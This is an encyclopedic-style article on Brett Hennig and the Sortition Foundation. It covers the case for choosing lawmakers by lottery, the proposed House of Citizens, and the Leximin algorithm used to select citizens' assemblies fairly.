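# Brett Hennig: from astrophysics to the Sortition Foundation

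## Hennig's career and the founding of the Sortition Foundation

Brett Hennig is an author and campaigner who wants lawmakers to be chosen by lottery instead of election. He co-founded the Sortition Foundation, a UK-based not-for-profit company that selects members of the public by lot to deliberate for governments and other clients, and campaigns for lawmakers to be chosen the same way. He came to this work after a doctorate in astrophysics, a string of unrelated jobs and some discouraging years in activism and politics. His career is of interest mainly because it combines a radical proposal with a fairly routine service. The foundation recruits people for panels commissioned by elected authorities, and Hennig has long treated those panels as a step towards permanent bodies with real power.

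### Sortition and citizens' assemblies

Sortition means choosing the members of a public body by lottery instead of by election or appointment. The Sortition Foundation's everyday name for it is a democratic lottery. Ancient Athens is the usual precedent. In his talk *What if we replaced politicians with randomly selected people?*, Hennig said that the Athenians filled the vast majority of their political posts by lot, using an allotment machine called a kleroterion, and thought of elections as an aristocratic device. However, they elected their military commanders, and only male citizens over thirty could enter the draw for office.

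Most people in common-law countries already know one form of sortition, the trial jury. *Sortition Can Help Cure What Ails Our Democracy* (2025), an essay by Terry Bouricius in Jacobin, presents the jury as a model for much wider use. Michigan has gone further than juries with a state commission that has the final say over its electoral maps and whose members are chosen in three rounds of random draws, as Bagenstos describes in *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy?* (2026).

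A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions on a public question. The Sortition Foundation's brochure *Sortition Services* (2025) puts the typical size at between 50 and 100 people. Organisers usually constrain the draw so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, gender and region, a method called stratified selection.

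### From astrophysics to political theory

Almost all public information about Hennig's early working life comes from short biographies written for events. The one that accompanied the TED talk lists a PhD in astrophysics and work as a taxi driver, software engineer, social justice activist and mathematics tutor, all before the Sortition Foundation. Byline Festival's *What if we replaced politicians with randomly selected people?*, a notice for an August 2018 event, has the same list in nearly the same words, and newDemocracy's *Brett Hennig TEDx Talk* shortens it to a parenthesis. The shared phrasing suggests that the organisers copied a single text, presumably Hennig's own, so the agreement should not count as independent confirmation. The list gives no dates or employers, so even the order of the jobs is uncertain.

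The TED biography and GLOBALCIT's *Hennig, Brett*, a later profile from an academic observatory on citizenship, both describe Hennig's several years in civil society organisations and politics as "disheartening". According to both, he found a way forward in a trilogy by the political philosophers Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri (*Empire*, *Multitude* and *Commonwealth*). Reading it led him to research network forms of democracy, and that research became the book *The End of Politicians*, which argues for replacing elections with sortition.

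Hennig gave a different starting point in his 2019 blog post *Legislature by Lot*, where he credited *Deepening Democracy*, a collection on institutions that give ordinary citizens a direct role in government, with having "started me down the path I'm now on". The sociologist Erik Olin Wright co-edited the collection for Real Utopias, a book series he conceived. The two accounts are compatible, since one set of books could have given Hennig a general interest in democracy without politicians and the other some working examples. But Hennig wrote the post partly as a tribute to Wright, who had recently died, so he may have given the book more emphasis than he otherwise would have.

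Wright praised *The End of Politicians* as "a powerful critique and provocative alternative", a line Hennig's biographies have quoted ever since. He also co-organised the 2017 workshop in Madison, Wisconsin, where Hennig and academics debated what a legislature chosen by lot should look like. The two were friendly, and Hennig recalled them singing "Bella Ciao" at Wright's house.

### A campaign first, then a company

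The Sortition Foundation was a campaign for about two years before it became a company. Posts on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, including *Sortition*, give a rough date for its launch. One post announced a campaign, launched the week before, to build a movement demanding that sortition replace elections. The editor later added that the group had changed its name. The blog then advertised a Sortition Foundation discussion at a gathering called Occupy Democracy in London's Parliament Square on Saturday 14 February. That date fell on a Saturday in 2015, so the campaign had almost certainly launched by the start of that month.

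By January 2016 the foundation had a draft strategy, which it announced in *#LordsReform*. It first proposed a one-off "Citizens' Parliament" on the future of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. It would have 650 members, one from each electoral district, half of them women, with educational levels that matched the census. They would deliberate for a year with facilitators and balanced information, and their proposal would then go to a referendum. The foundation hoped this would show that randomly selected people could handle a highly charged subject. It also said that the members might recommend a senate chosen by lot, and that this would be its next campaign.

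Some readers of Equality by Lot were not persuaded. One doubted that volunteers could mirror the country, and cited an opt-out rate of 96% for an earlier assembly in British Columbia. If nearly everyone invited declines, a group can match the census on age and sex and still consist largely of political enthusiasts. Another reader thought that one-off bodies were a distraction, and that the foundation should press for permanent ones with paid members and long terms. Hennig replied that he was following the newDemocracy Foundation in Australia, which had by then held about 15 such events and likewise saw them as steps towards permanent bodies. He wrote that all of them had been successful, "at least by my terms".

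That reply fairly describes the strategy the foundation has kept to, though it is not yet clear whether the strategy works. By 2025 the foundation had, by its own count, supported hundreds of deliberative events, but it was still campaigning for a permanent chamber at Westminster chosen by lot.

The organisation scheduled its first annual general meeting for 6 April 2016 in central London, on the same day as a strategy workshop for the Lords campaign. Hennig was also raising money for *The End of Politicians* through Unbound, a publisher that funds books by advance pledges. Equality by Lot's *Reminder* reports that the book was 75% funded shortly before two events in June. At these events, the founders of the Dutch G1000, which brings together randomly selected people from a community to discuss what matters most to it, were to help start a British version.

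The foundation was incorporated on 4 March 2017 as a private company limited by guarantee without share capital, according to *Company Overview for SORTITION FOUNDATION (10652142)* from Companies House, the UK's register of companies. Such a company has no shareholders, and its members promise to contribute a set sum if it is wound up. Many British non-profits use this form. Because of this incorporation, the foundation dates its establishment to 2017 in its brochure, although it had been campaigning under the same name since 2015.

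Seven people became directors on the day of incorporation, according to the Companies House list of officers: Hennig, Ayesha Garrett, Keith Garrett, Barnaby Jackson, Paul Mackilligin, Sarah Matthews and Stephanie Riach. The occupations on the register include heating engineer, fine artist, project manager and Linux systems administrator. The list suggests that the foundation was a collective effort from early on, but it does not establish who the founders were, because the campaign was already two years old and Hennig's biographies do not name the other co-founders. "Co-founder", the word in the foundation's own notices since 2016, fits the evidence better than "president and founder", which the International Crisis Group used on the page for its podcast *Could Citizens' Assemblies Save Democracy?* (2022).

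The company has paying members as well as directors. Participedia's *Sortition Foundation* (2020), an entry in an online catalogue of participation projects, describes membership as a way to support the work financially. For some years the foundation elected its directors, although it campaigns against elections. In a late 2020 newsletter, which Ethical Markets reposted as *After a busy year…. it's time to strategise and campaign!*, the foundation told members that it was discussing how to move away from electing directors.

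According to the same newsletter, the foundation's business had grown quickly, especially in the Australian state of Victoria, where a change to local government law had raised demand. The foundation had helped with four assemblies in Australia in all of 2020 and expected as many as ten in the first three months of 2021. It welcomed the growth because the work made sortition look normal and put the foundation in a position to campaign, beginning with a petition for a House of Citizens in the Scottish Parliament.

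### Public roles from 2016 to 2026

Hennig's public profile grew alongside the company. In November 2016 the *Guardian Weekly* printed a letter from Hennig under the heading "Time to get rid of elections". The letter replied to a column from the previous month and happened to appear in the issue with Donald Trump's election victory on the cover. The foundation then published a paper with the Scottish think tank Common Weal and newDemocracy on a second chamber, chosen by lot, for the Scottish Parliament. An online notice of April 2017, *The Sortition Foundation*, names Hennig as a co-author.

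The Madison workshop took place from 15 to 17 September 2017. Academics, researchers and activists came to respond to a proposal by the organisers, Wright and Penn State professor John Gastil, for a legislature with one elected chamber and one chosen by lot. Hennig disagreed with the premise, and his chapter in the resulting book, *Legislature by Lot* (Verso, 2019), questions whether sortition should only ever accompany an elected chamber, which put him at the more radical end of the discussion.

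Hennig's most widely seen talk was at TEDxDanubia, an independently organised TED event in Hungary. A recording was online by early 2018. Hennig reported on Equality by Lot that TED promoted it to the front page of its website later that year, and one copy of the page shows more than 1.6 million views. On 11 March 2018 Hennig gave a longer version, titled "Back to the Future for a Real Democracy", at Conway Hall in London. Hennig was interviewed on National Public Radio in the United States in October, two days after a panel at the Scottish Festival of Politics.

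In January 2018 the foundation and some 15 other organisations, from Australia, Japan, Canada and several European countries, set up Democracy R&D, an international network of groups that use sortition. Three of the foundation's directors were due to attend the network's second meeting, in Paris a year later.

From about 2020, the record has more about assemblies and less about talks. In 2020 the foundation organised the Budapest Climate Assembly with DemNet, a Hungarian non-governmental organisation. *Sustainability and Politics*, a study of how that assembly came about, found that the two groups developed its themes and agenda as well as running it, so the foundation did more than draw the names. The foundation also helped to run the Global Assembly, whose members came from around the world, and later had a part in a People's Panel on AI. Hennig co-wrote a paper in *Nature* on fair ways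 of selecting assembly members.

Practical involvement seems to have made Hennig a more exacting critic of assemblies, including those the foundation works on. One was a pilot European Citizens' Assembly that the Democratic Odyssey, a civil society campaign, planned for Athens in September 2024. In *The advantages and perils of a civil-society-led European Citizens' Assembly*, Hennig praised the ambition but listed weaknesses. The organisers had given extra places to people from the Athens area, which would skew the group towards city dwellers. Hennig expected only about 12 hours of deliberation and thought it almost certain that the results would have no direct political effect. He also objected to giving campaigners a place in the assembly, arguing that they tend to be articulate, intimidating and sure that they know the answers. They should have "the power to inform, but not the power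 to decide". Hennig's years in civil society organisations give the remark some weight, although he did not tie it to any personal experience.

The foundation has stayed small. Endole's *Sortition Foundation*, a company-data page from early February 2026, shows nine employees and net assets of about £55,000 at the end of March 2025, down 28% on the year before. It lists eight officers without names, but one director's nationality, country of residence and month of birth all match Hennig's entry at Companies House, so Hennig was almost certainly still on the board. The other six directors at incorporation had all resigned by July 2024.

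## The case for lawmakers chosen by lottery

In *The End of Politicians*, Hennig aims to do without elected politicians altogether, which is further than many people who favour sortition would go, at least in public. The journalist Hugh Pope, whose recommendation of the book appears in Five Books' *Books by Brett Hennig*, called the idea a red line for some of them. He suspected that many would like to see everything done by sortition but accept compromises because they need to win over the existing establishment. The case depends partly on who ends up in parliament under each system, and partly on the harder claim that the things people value in elections would survive without them.

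### What elections select for

Hennig's first premise is that elections produce governments unlike the people they govern. At an August 2022 panel, transcribed in *Debating Sortition* (Hennig, Lafont and colleagues, 2023), he said that elections are not democratic. He cited Aristotle, Montesquieu and Rousseau for the view that lotteries belong to democracy and elections to aristocracy, in the old sense of rule by the supposed best. Voters look for a candidate who stands out, and money, education, connections or a famous name can help. Hennig, who was living in Hungary, said that lots of Hungarians are not like Viktor Orbán, then prime minister.

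A parliament could be aristocratic in Aristotle's sense and still govern well, so figures on who wins elections are better evidence than the old authorities. In *Une assemblée parlementaire tirée au sort ?*, a review of the book *Legislature by Lot*, Buge (2019) repeats figures from a chapter of the book showing that US senators had a median wealth of $3.1 million and that 79% of them were men.

Gastil and Wright, who organised the Madison workshop behind that book, share most of this diagnosis. In their essay they add that campaigns depend on concentrated wealth, that partisan contests reward ambition, ego and stubbornness, and that winners take office already committed to their party's solutions. Party leaders may block a measure that everyone thinks is right because passing it would give their rivals a victory.

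### Why a random sample might do better

In the TEDx talk, Hennig asked the audience to imagine that a stratified draw put some of them in parliament for a couple of years. He argued that such a group would move beyond the raw public opinion that a poll or referendum captures. He also cited the wisdom of crowds and the idea that diversity can trump ability when a group works on society's problems.

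At the 2022 panel Hennig gave a more careful version of the argument, taken from the political theorist John Dryzek. In an ideal democracy everyone would study an issue, discuss it with people unlike themselves and then decide. A whole country cannot do that, so a representative sample simulates it. Much of Hennig's case depends on this step, because people outside the chamber then have a reason to accept the result, namely that the members decided roughly what everyone would have decided under the same conditions.

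For that to be true, the sample has to resemble the public in the ways that matter. Hennig told the panel that people who volunteer for assemblies are typically much better educated than the population, and that organisers try to correct for this in the final draw. Sonia Bussu, who studies public participation, replied that people who distrust institutions may throw the invitation away, and that some people never get one. Hennig agreed that these were faults. He said the foundation was experimenting with knocking on doors, although that would still miss people without a home. Compulsory service would reduce self-selection further, but Buge points out that legislators serve for years, while jurors serve for only a few weeks.

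The argument from diversity also has a limit. Individual mistakes tend to cancel out in a varied group, but only if the members make different mistakes. Variety does not help if they all rely on the same bad briefing.

### Accountability, equality and legitimacy without a vote

Hennig's chapter in *Legislature by Lot* is called "Who Needs Elections? Accountability, Equality, and Legitimacy Under Sortition". Of the three qualities in its title, equality is probably the easiest to defend. Elections give each ballot equal weight, as Gastil and Wright put it, and sortition gives each citizen an equal chance of selection. But that chance would be very small. In the UK, which has roughly 54 million adults, a chamber of 450 people with two-year terms would give each adult about a 1 in 4,000 chance of serving over sixty years. If there were no elections, almost no one would ever have a formal say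 in who makes the law.

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University who debated Hennig on the 2022 panel, made a similar objection. She argued that sortition with real power lets a tiny group think and decide for everyone else, who can neither remove the members nor shape their agenda and so must defer to them blindly. She also doubted that it would produce better results. Many policies work only if the public cooperates, for example by getting vaccinated or changing how they travel, and persuading the members of an assembly does not persuade anyone outside it. Lafont supports citizens' assemblies, but wants them to help the public form its opinions instead of deciding on its behalf.

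Hennig replied that accountability comes from the whole system, including a free press, civil society, independent courts and civil liberties, and does not depend on elections. A second-term US president cannot stand again, yet nobody thinks such a president is unaccountable. Assembly members must present and justify their report in public, which Hennig regards as the main part of accountability. Jane Mansbridge, another contributor to *Legislature by Lot*, has a similar notion of "deliberative accountability". However, Buge quotes Mansbridge as opposing any legislative system based entirely on lot, because too much that is valuable to democracy would be lost.

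Hennig's objection to Lafont's phrase "zero accountability" seems fair. But his reply shows only that members would have to explain themselves, not how the public could remove them if the explanation was bad. The presidential example is weaker than it looks, because a second-term president usually has a party that wants to win the next election. Most assemblies so far have made recommendations that elected governments could reject. Giving reasons in public may be enough for such advisory bodies, but it is a weaker safeguard for one that makes binding law.

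Lafont also thought that randomly chosen members would be easier to capture than politicians, since they hold power only once and briefly, and a company could offer them a life-changing job. The political scientist Samuel Bagg answered that a ban on such jobs would be fairer to ordinary people than to career officials, who have trained for years in one field. But he was thinking of people who serve for a weekend, a week or perhaps a month on a narrow question. Bagg prefers to give randomly selected citizens limited oversight tasks and doubts that they should take on legislation in general.

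On legitimacy, Hennig pointed to Ireland, where citizens' assemblies considered same-sex marriage and abortion, and to the French assembly on climate. He complained that elected chambers tend to ignore or gut the assemblies' proposals. Ireland is an awkward example for someone who wants to abolish voting for lawmakers, because an elected parliament convened the assemblies and voters decided on the marriage and abortion changes in referendums in 2015 and 2018. The Irish assemblies are good evidence that ordinary people can deal sensibly with a divisive subject, but they don't show whether the rest of the country would have accepted their decisions without a vote.

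### One elected chamber or none

*Legislature by Lot* presents differing views on what to do with elections once sortition has a place in parliament. Gastil and Wright proposed a legislature whose two chambers would have equal powers. According to Buge, the randomly selected members would serve for two or five years on the same pay as elected ones. They would work in committees, hear experts and have their own staff, and they could expel a member who damaged the chamber's work.

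Gastil and Wright argued for keeping the elected chamber because it would encourage political parties to develop, provide a way to settle conflicts that consensus cannot resolve, and bring forward political leaders. Hennig was not persuaded. Terry Bouricius also disagreed in *Why Hybrid Bicameralism Is Not Right for Sortition* (2018), where he called the benefits of keeping elections "illusory" and objected to giving a single chamber every kind of legislative work.

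In a mixed system, one chamber would claim authority because people voted for it and the other because it resembles them. A group of Belgian contributors to the book argued that these ideas of representation undermine each other. Hennig could take that as a reason to drop elections eventually, while someone with Lafont's views could take it as a reason to keep sortition advisory.

There is little evidence to settle the matter. Buge notes that no parliament chosen by lot has ever existed, even in Athens, where many separate bodies shared the work. Modern assemblies chosen by lot have usually met for a few days on one subject without power to decide, so they have not faced determined lobbying or bribery. Bouricius himself called a legislature chosen by lot a "leap of faith". Other contributors feared that one bad experience could discredit sortition for a long time. Many preferred a gradual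 approach, which Gastil and Wright accepted in their closing reply.

### Starting with second chambers

Hennig's practical proposals are also gradual. On his website, he described second chambers of a representative random sample as "probably" the first step towards the end of politicians. His 2017 paper applied this idea to the Scottish Parliament, which has only one chamber. Common Weal's *A Citizens’ Assembly for the Scottish Parliament* proposed a second chamber of 73 members and set out several options for how much power its members should have. Hennig was less happy with the coverage in *The National*, where the headline focused on the proposed salary and called the members Scottish "Lords".

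The idea later won support in Scotland, where over 80% of the Citizens' Assembly wanted a "house of citizens" to scrutinise government proposals and give assent to bills, as North Edinburgh News' *Democracy* reports. Members had just taken part in an assembly and thought highly of it, so they were inclined to favour the idea. The Electoral Reform Society, which collected around 2,000 signatures for the proposal, also cited a YouGov poll in which 45% of Scots supported it, 14% opposed it and about four in ten took neither side.

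Proposals have differed on how members would be selected. Neil Mackay's Big Read in the *Herald* quotes Hennig in favour of a Scottish chamber on "the jury model" and describes a national database of volunteers. Jurors are not volunteers, and such a database would attract people who already want to be in politics. The foundation's plan for Westminster instead starts with invitations sent at random.

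### How the House of Citizens would work

The 858 Project is the foundation's campaign to replace the House of Lords with a House of Citizens. It launched on 3 June 2024, when the foundation published a report called *Trust and Citizens*, according to London Loves Business' *Lack of trust is the main reason why people will not vote* (2024). Civic Tech Field Guide's *The 858 Project* gives 2025 as the founding year, but that must be a mistake. Richard O'Brien, the foundation's head of public affairs, explained in the Fabian Society article *People power* that the name refers to the 858 years between 1166, when Henry II introduced juries, and 2024.

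*True Representation Sketchbook* (2025), a post on Equality by Lot, sets out the selection process from the campaign's website:

1. Officials send invitations to 30,000 citizens drawn by lot, asking them to register their interest and to attend a day of information and discussion.
2. After that day, those who want to continue give details such as gender, age, place of residence, education, income, ethnicity and disability.
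3. An independent body, such as the Electoral Commission, works with the Office for National Statistics to draw a final group that matches the UK population.

The chamber would have up to 450 members with two-year terms. O'Brien specifies that each would serve only once.

The planned number of invitations, 30,000, looks low. A critic of the foundation cited an opt-out rate for British Columbia that implies 4% of people said yes. At that rate, 1,200 people would volunteer for 450 places. More than one in three would get in, which leaves limited room to correct a pool that is short of, for example, poorer people without degrees. The rate might be lower for a two-year term, which is a much bigger commitment than a few weekends, though good pay might bring in more people. The organisers could also send more letters.

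The campaign wants the chamber to have powers equivalent to those of the present House of Lords, and the role of the elected House of Commons to stay the same. Members could shape, challenge and if necessary reject government bills, and could introduce their own. The Lords can only delay most bills, since the Commons can usually insist after about a year. The campaign would also let members instigate citizens' assemblies and independent public inquiries. At present, ministers set up statutory inquiries, so the proposal seems to go somewhat beyond the Lords' current powers.

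O'Brien argues that MPs will never accept an elected second chamber because it would rival the Commons, whereas a House of Citizens "would have legitimacy without rivalling the Commons". This is hard to reconcile with Hennig's argument that a random sample represents the public better than elected politicians do. If he is right, members of a House of Citizens would have good grounds to defy the Commons. Hennig has also openly called second chambers a first step towards replacing politicians, so MPs who read both writers might reasonably worry about where the plan leads.

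### Experts on tap

The campaign responds to the worry that ordinary people lack expertise by saying that experts would guide them, "on tap but not on top". O'Brien adds that the chamber could still consult the genuine experts now in the Lords. In his essay on Michigan's redistricting commission, Bagenstos says that advocates too often use a slogan almost identical to "on tap but not on top" to dismiss the problem.

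The commission is a useful test because its members had final authority. Michigan's voters created it in 2018 to stop party insiders from drawing electoral districts. An earlier bipartisan commission had deadlocked every time it tried, in 1964, 1972 and 1982. The new one had fairly minimal qualifications for applicants and places for both main parties and unaffiliated voters. Bagenstos judges its first round a success overall because most members were real outsiders, they worked very openly, and their maps scored exceptionally well on partisan fairness.

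But a federal court struck down several state legislative districts in the Detroit area because race had unconstitutionally determined their boundaries. The commission's voting-rights experts had told members to keep the Black share of the voting-age population between 35% and 45%. Members followed this mistaken advice almost entirely, against their own judgement and the loud objections of Detroit residents. The commission had hired only one outside lawyer on voting rights and treated its general counsel's job as enforcing that lawyer's advice.

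Bagenstos helped draft the amendment that set up the commission, so he has a stake in its reputation, which if anything makes his criticism more credible. He concludes that better technical training would not be enough. Members need to hear lawyers who really disagree, and they need the confidence to resolve the uncertainty themselves, as elected legislators do. The amendment had strict rules against partisan insiders but no comparable rules for experts.

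The House of Citizens would face the same problem over a much wider range of subjects. Its members would be newcomers, and their single two-year term would end about when they had learned the job. Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher who shared a webinar with Hennig in April 2025, has a different design that might help. *True Representation Sketchbook* describes it as twenty chambers of 450 people, each handling one area, such as health or immigration. Members would serve for three years, with a third replaced annually, so newcomers would always have experienced colleagues. Guerrero would pay members perhaps $100,000 a year or more, and would bar certain people and organisations from contacting them during service or paying them before or after it. The drawback is that the institution would be far larger and less familiar, with 9,000 members in all.

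### The campaign's polls and claims

The foundation paid YouGov to ask adults in Great Britain, in two successive years, which option they preferred for the future of the Lords. YouGov polled more than 2,000 people online for the first survey on 18 and 19 April 2023, according to Byline Times' *The Idea to Overhaul the House of Lords that Politicians Aren’t Talking* (2023). London Loves Business published most of the second survey's figures on the day of the 858 launch.

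| Option | April 2023 | Published June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent or rolling citizens' assembly | 23% | 24% |
| Elected chamber | 18% | 18% |
| Abolition without replacement | 13% | 14% |
| Appointed chamber without hereditary peers | 10% | 11% |
| Keep the Lords as it is | 10% | Not reported |
| Regional representatives | 5% | 5% |
| Unsure | 21% | Not reported |

O'Brien wrote that a House of Citizens "outperforms every other proposal" by a considerable margin. It came first both times, and its lead of five or six points is probably too large to be sampling error. But fewer than one person in four chose it, and in 2023 almost as many were unsure. Most respondents had probably never thought about the idea, so their views could easily change during a real campaign.

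The claims about trust are less precise. At the launch, the foundation's director James Robertson said that British people trust each other nearly five times more than their MPs to decide in their interests. The campaign's crowdfunding page, The 858 Project's *Scrap the Lords* (2025), says that people trust citizens' assemblies four times more than politicians. Equality by Lot traces a version of that figure to a 2024 poll in a foundation paper, where the comparison was with MPs. A ratio alone does not show that many people trust assemblies, since it would be the same if 8% trusted assemblies and 2% trusted politicians.

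The campaign's website falsely said that the House of Citizens would be the first legislature in the world to be 50% women. A reader of Equality by Lot pointed out that women hold over 60% of the seats in Rwanda's lower house. Rwanda elects that house and reserves some seats for women, so elections can produce gender balance if the rules require it. A better argument for the campaign is that a stratified lottery could match the population on many more traits at once.

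The campaign's well-known supporters include the actor Mark Rylance and the cookery writer Delia Smith. *Aristocrats and oligarchs*, a page of posts on Equality by Lot, names Baroness Smith of Llanfaes, then the youngest member of the Lords, as another. It also notes that George Monbiot, the columnist Hennig replied to in his 2016 letter, called sortition "a formula for disaster" in 2017 but had come to support it by 2024.

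Persuading people in power will be harder. In a 2017 survey that Buge cites, 77% of Belgian parliamentarians opposed a chamber chosen by lot, against 40% of citizens. UK politicians are fairly open to working with deliberative bodies such as citizens' assemblies, though this is very different from giving one a veto. Carnegie UK's *Poll reveals politicians’ attitudes toward initiatives like citizens’ juries* (2026) reports that 64% of MPs had worked with such a body or would consider it. Savanta carried out that poll for Carnegie UK, so the Sortition Foundation did not pay for it. Lord Forsyth, the Lord Speaker, has defended the present chamber because it makes hundreds of amendments each year and costs about a quarter as much as the Commons. He also noted that an older plan for a senate of the regions and nations seems to be under consideration again, although O'Brien had written off the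 regional approach.

The campaign now plans to start with a permanent citizens' assembly in Greater Manchester, followed by more regional assemblies and only then a House of Citizens. Its crowdfunding appeal for this plan, whose main run ended in November 2025, raised £2,114.

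## How the Sortition Foundation selects people

The Sortition Foundation runs its lotteries in two stages, the same design it proposes for the House of Citizens. It first sends invitations to random addresses, then makes a stratified draw from the people who reply. The second stage is harder because the people who reply are not a random sample of those invited.

### From invitation to assembly

The client and the foundation first agree on the size of the assembly and the area it should cover. For an assembly of 50, according to the Sortition Foundation's brochure, staff draw 15,000 households from an address database, such as Royal Mail's in the UK. Invited people reply online or by phone and give details such as their age, gender, education, ethnicity and location. Some projects also ask about disability or attitudes to the topic. Everyone who replies joins the pool for a second draw. Staff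 then phone the people selected to confirm that they can still attend, replace those who cannot, and send the client a statistical breakdown of the process.

The first draw picks households, so people do not all have quite the same chance of selection. The Sortition Foundation's *Why Sortition Algorithms?* explains that organisers typically keep only one respondent per address. This stops a single home from supplying several members, but it gives someone who lives alone a better chance than someone who lives with four other willing adults.

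The foundation makes the second draw with its own open-source program, StratifySelect. A companion program, GroupSelect, assigns members to tables so that each table is varied and members meet different people from one session to the next. The Sortition Foundation's *Democratic Lottery Selection & Stratification* describes both programs and says that no organisation's position on an issue can influence a selection. Open code makes the draw easier to check, but before the software runs, people still have to decide which traits count and how many places each should get.

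### Why the pool needs quotas

In the foundation's example, 10,000 letters bring in about 400 replies for 50 places. That 4% response rate is realistic. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021), the *Nature* paper that Hennig co-wrote, reports average response rates between 2% and 5%.

Volunteers tend to be better educated than average, as Hennig told the 2022 panel. In the United States, they also tend to be wealthier, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Fairer Democracy* (2021). Older people may have more time to reply, and people in poorer areas may doubt that an assembly would listen to them. A simple draw from the volunteers would reproduce these imbalances in the assembly.

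Organisers therefore set quotas, the minimum and maximum number of places for people with a given trait. A 40-person panel might need between 19 and 21 women. The 110-member Climate Assembly UK balanced seven traits: gender, age, region, education, ethnicity, urban or rural residence, and views on climate. About 80% of the UK population lives in urban areas, so organisers reserved 88 places for urban residents and 22 for rural ones, as Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* explains.

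The drawback is that people in the pool no longer have equal chances of selection. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) gives the example of a 100-person panel on climate change. In the population, 18% of people are not very concerned about the subject, so the organisers want between 16 and 20 such members. But only 50 of the 1,000 volunteers (5%) are in this group. Any lottery that meets the quota must give them at least 16 places, so their average chance is at least 32%. The other 950 volunteers share at most 84 places, so their average chance is below 9%.

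### The fairest lottery that meets the quotas

Some inequality in volunteers' chances of selection is unavoidable, but the foundation's previous algorithm, which the *Nature* paper calls Legacy, added much more. It filled the panel one person at a time, picking at random from the people who seemed unlikely to cause a quota problem later. This usually produced a panel that met the quotas, but nobody controlled each volunteer's chance of being chosen.

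Flanigan and colleagues started from whole panels instead. A valid panel is a group of the required size, taken from the pool, that meets every quota. A lottery gives each valid panel a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. A volunteer's chance of serving is the sum of the probabilities of all the valid panels that include that person. With *n* people in the pool and *k* places, the volunteers' chances always add up to *k*, so the average chance is *k*/*n*. The choice of lottery affects only how the chances are divided among the volunteers.

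Their algorithm, Leximin, looks for the lottery that makes the smallest individual chance as large as possible. If several lotteries tie, it takes the one with the largest second-smallest chance, then the third-smallest, and so on.

Suppose, for example, that two places must go to one woman and one man, one of them young and the other old. The pool has one young woman, three old women, one old man and three young men. The young woman can serve only with the old man, since every other man is young. Each old woman can serve with any of the three young men, so there are ten valid pairs in total.

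Picking one of the ten pairs uniformly at random would give the young woman and the old man a 10% chance each, because they appear in only one pair. The other six people each appear in three pairs and would have a 30% chance. Leximin would draw the young woman and the old man with probability 1/4 and each of the other nine pairs with probability 1/12. Each old woman and each young man would then have a chance of 3 × 1/12, so all eight people would have a 25% chance.

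Half of this pool are women and half are young, as the quotas require, so the inequality came entirely from the selection method, which gave people with a rare combination of traits a lower chance. The gap can be much wider in larger pools. With 100 old women and 100 young men instead of three of each, a uniform pick would give the young woman a chance of 1 in 10,001, while a better lottery could give everyone a chance of 1 in 101.

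Equal chances are not always possible. In an example from the supplement to the *Nature* paper, three young volunteers compete for two places and two old volunteers compete for one, so the chances average 2/3 for the young and 1/2 for the old. Leximin gives each volunteer the average for their age group, but Legacy gives one of the old volunteers only 1/3.

Real pools have far too many possible panels to list, since the number of ways to choose 100 people from 1,000 has 140 digits. But the researchers proved that a fairest lottery never needs more than a relatively small set of panels. Their program starts with a few valid panels, works out the fairest lottery over them, and searches for another panel that would improve it. It repeats this until no panel would help, which proves the lottery is optimal. The method has no guaranteed running time, because finding a valid panel is a hard problem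 in general. Eight of the ten real cases took three minutes or less on a 2017 laptop, and the slowest took 67 minutes.

### What changed in real pools

The ten cases came from six organisations in Europe and North America, with pools of 70 to 1,727 people and panels of 20 to 170. The researchers could calculate Leximin's chances exactly. For Legacy they ran the algorithm 10,000 times on each pool and counted how often each person came up. Half of the cases were the Sortition Foundation's own:

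| Pool | Places | Average chance | Lowest chance, Legacy | Lowest chance, Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 312 | 35 | 11.2% | 0.32% or less | 6.7% |
| 250 | 20 | 8.0% | 0.17% or less | 4.0% |
| 161 | 44 | 27.3% | 0.15% or less | 8.6% |
| 404 | 40 | 9.9% | 0.11% or less | 4.7% |
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% or less | 2.6% |

Across all ten pools, the person least likely to be selected under Leximin had between 26% and 65% of the average chance. Under Legacy, nine of the pools had at least one person with almost no chance. The exception was a pool whose quotas ruled out relatively few panels. In the median pool, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under Legacy than anyone had under Leximin.

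The people Legacy was least likely to select had many traits that were common among volunteers. Such people are more likely to volunteer in the first place, but not by enough to offset their low chance of selection. The lowest chance under Legacy was typically less than a hundredth of the average, and with response rates of 2% to 5%, nobody can be 100 times more likely than the average person to reply.

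Leximin still leaves a lot of inequality. The researchers also measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same chance of being selected. Leximin lowered it by between 5 and 16 percentage points in nine of the pools and barely changed it in the tenth. In the pool with the largest improvement, it was still 43%.

The foundation's brochure cites the *Nature* paper for the statement that its lottery "has been proven to give the fairest chance of selection". This is true in a narrow sense, because the proof takes the pool and the quotas as given and concerns only one measure of fairness. Another measure could favour a different lottery.

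Hennig helped frame the research problem and obtain the data, while the other four authors, all computer scientists, did the mathematics. Paul Gölz wrote the version that practitioners use. The paper lists Hennig's position at the foundation as a competing interest. This seems a minor concern because anyone can check the proofs and code, although the data on volunteers are not public. By June 2021 the foundation had used Leximin to select more than 40 panels, and groups in the United States, Denmark, Germany and Belgium had also adopted it.

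### What a fair draw cannot repair

If 4% of people reply to the invitation, the other 96% have no chance of being selected, however carefully the software draws from the pool. Quotas can ensure that enough people without degrees take part, but those who volunteered may still think differently from those who threw the letter away. Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021) made this criticism soon after the *Nature* paper came out, saying that organisers use quotas to "supposedly compensate" for a very unrepresentative pool. The criticism is right in principle, but how much it matters probably depends on the topic and on whether the people who ignore invitations have distinctive views about it.

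Traits without a quota are left to chance and self-selection, so a group that matches the census can still be full of political enthusiasts. Organisers can add a quota for attitudes, as Climate Assembly UK did, but they have to think of the trait beforehand and find reliable population figures for it. Each extra quota can also reduce the number of valid panels, leaving less room to even out people's chances of being selected.

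Quotas for individual traits can still leave combinations of those traits over- or underrepresented. The foundation normally sets separate targets for women and for young people, but not for young women. In the largest pool in the study, the share of some groups with two traits in common differed from their population share by more than 15 percentage points under both Legacy and Leximin. Flanigan and her co-authors say their framework could reduce these gaps.

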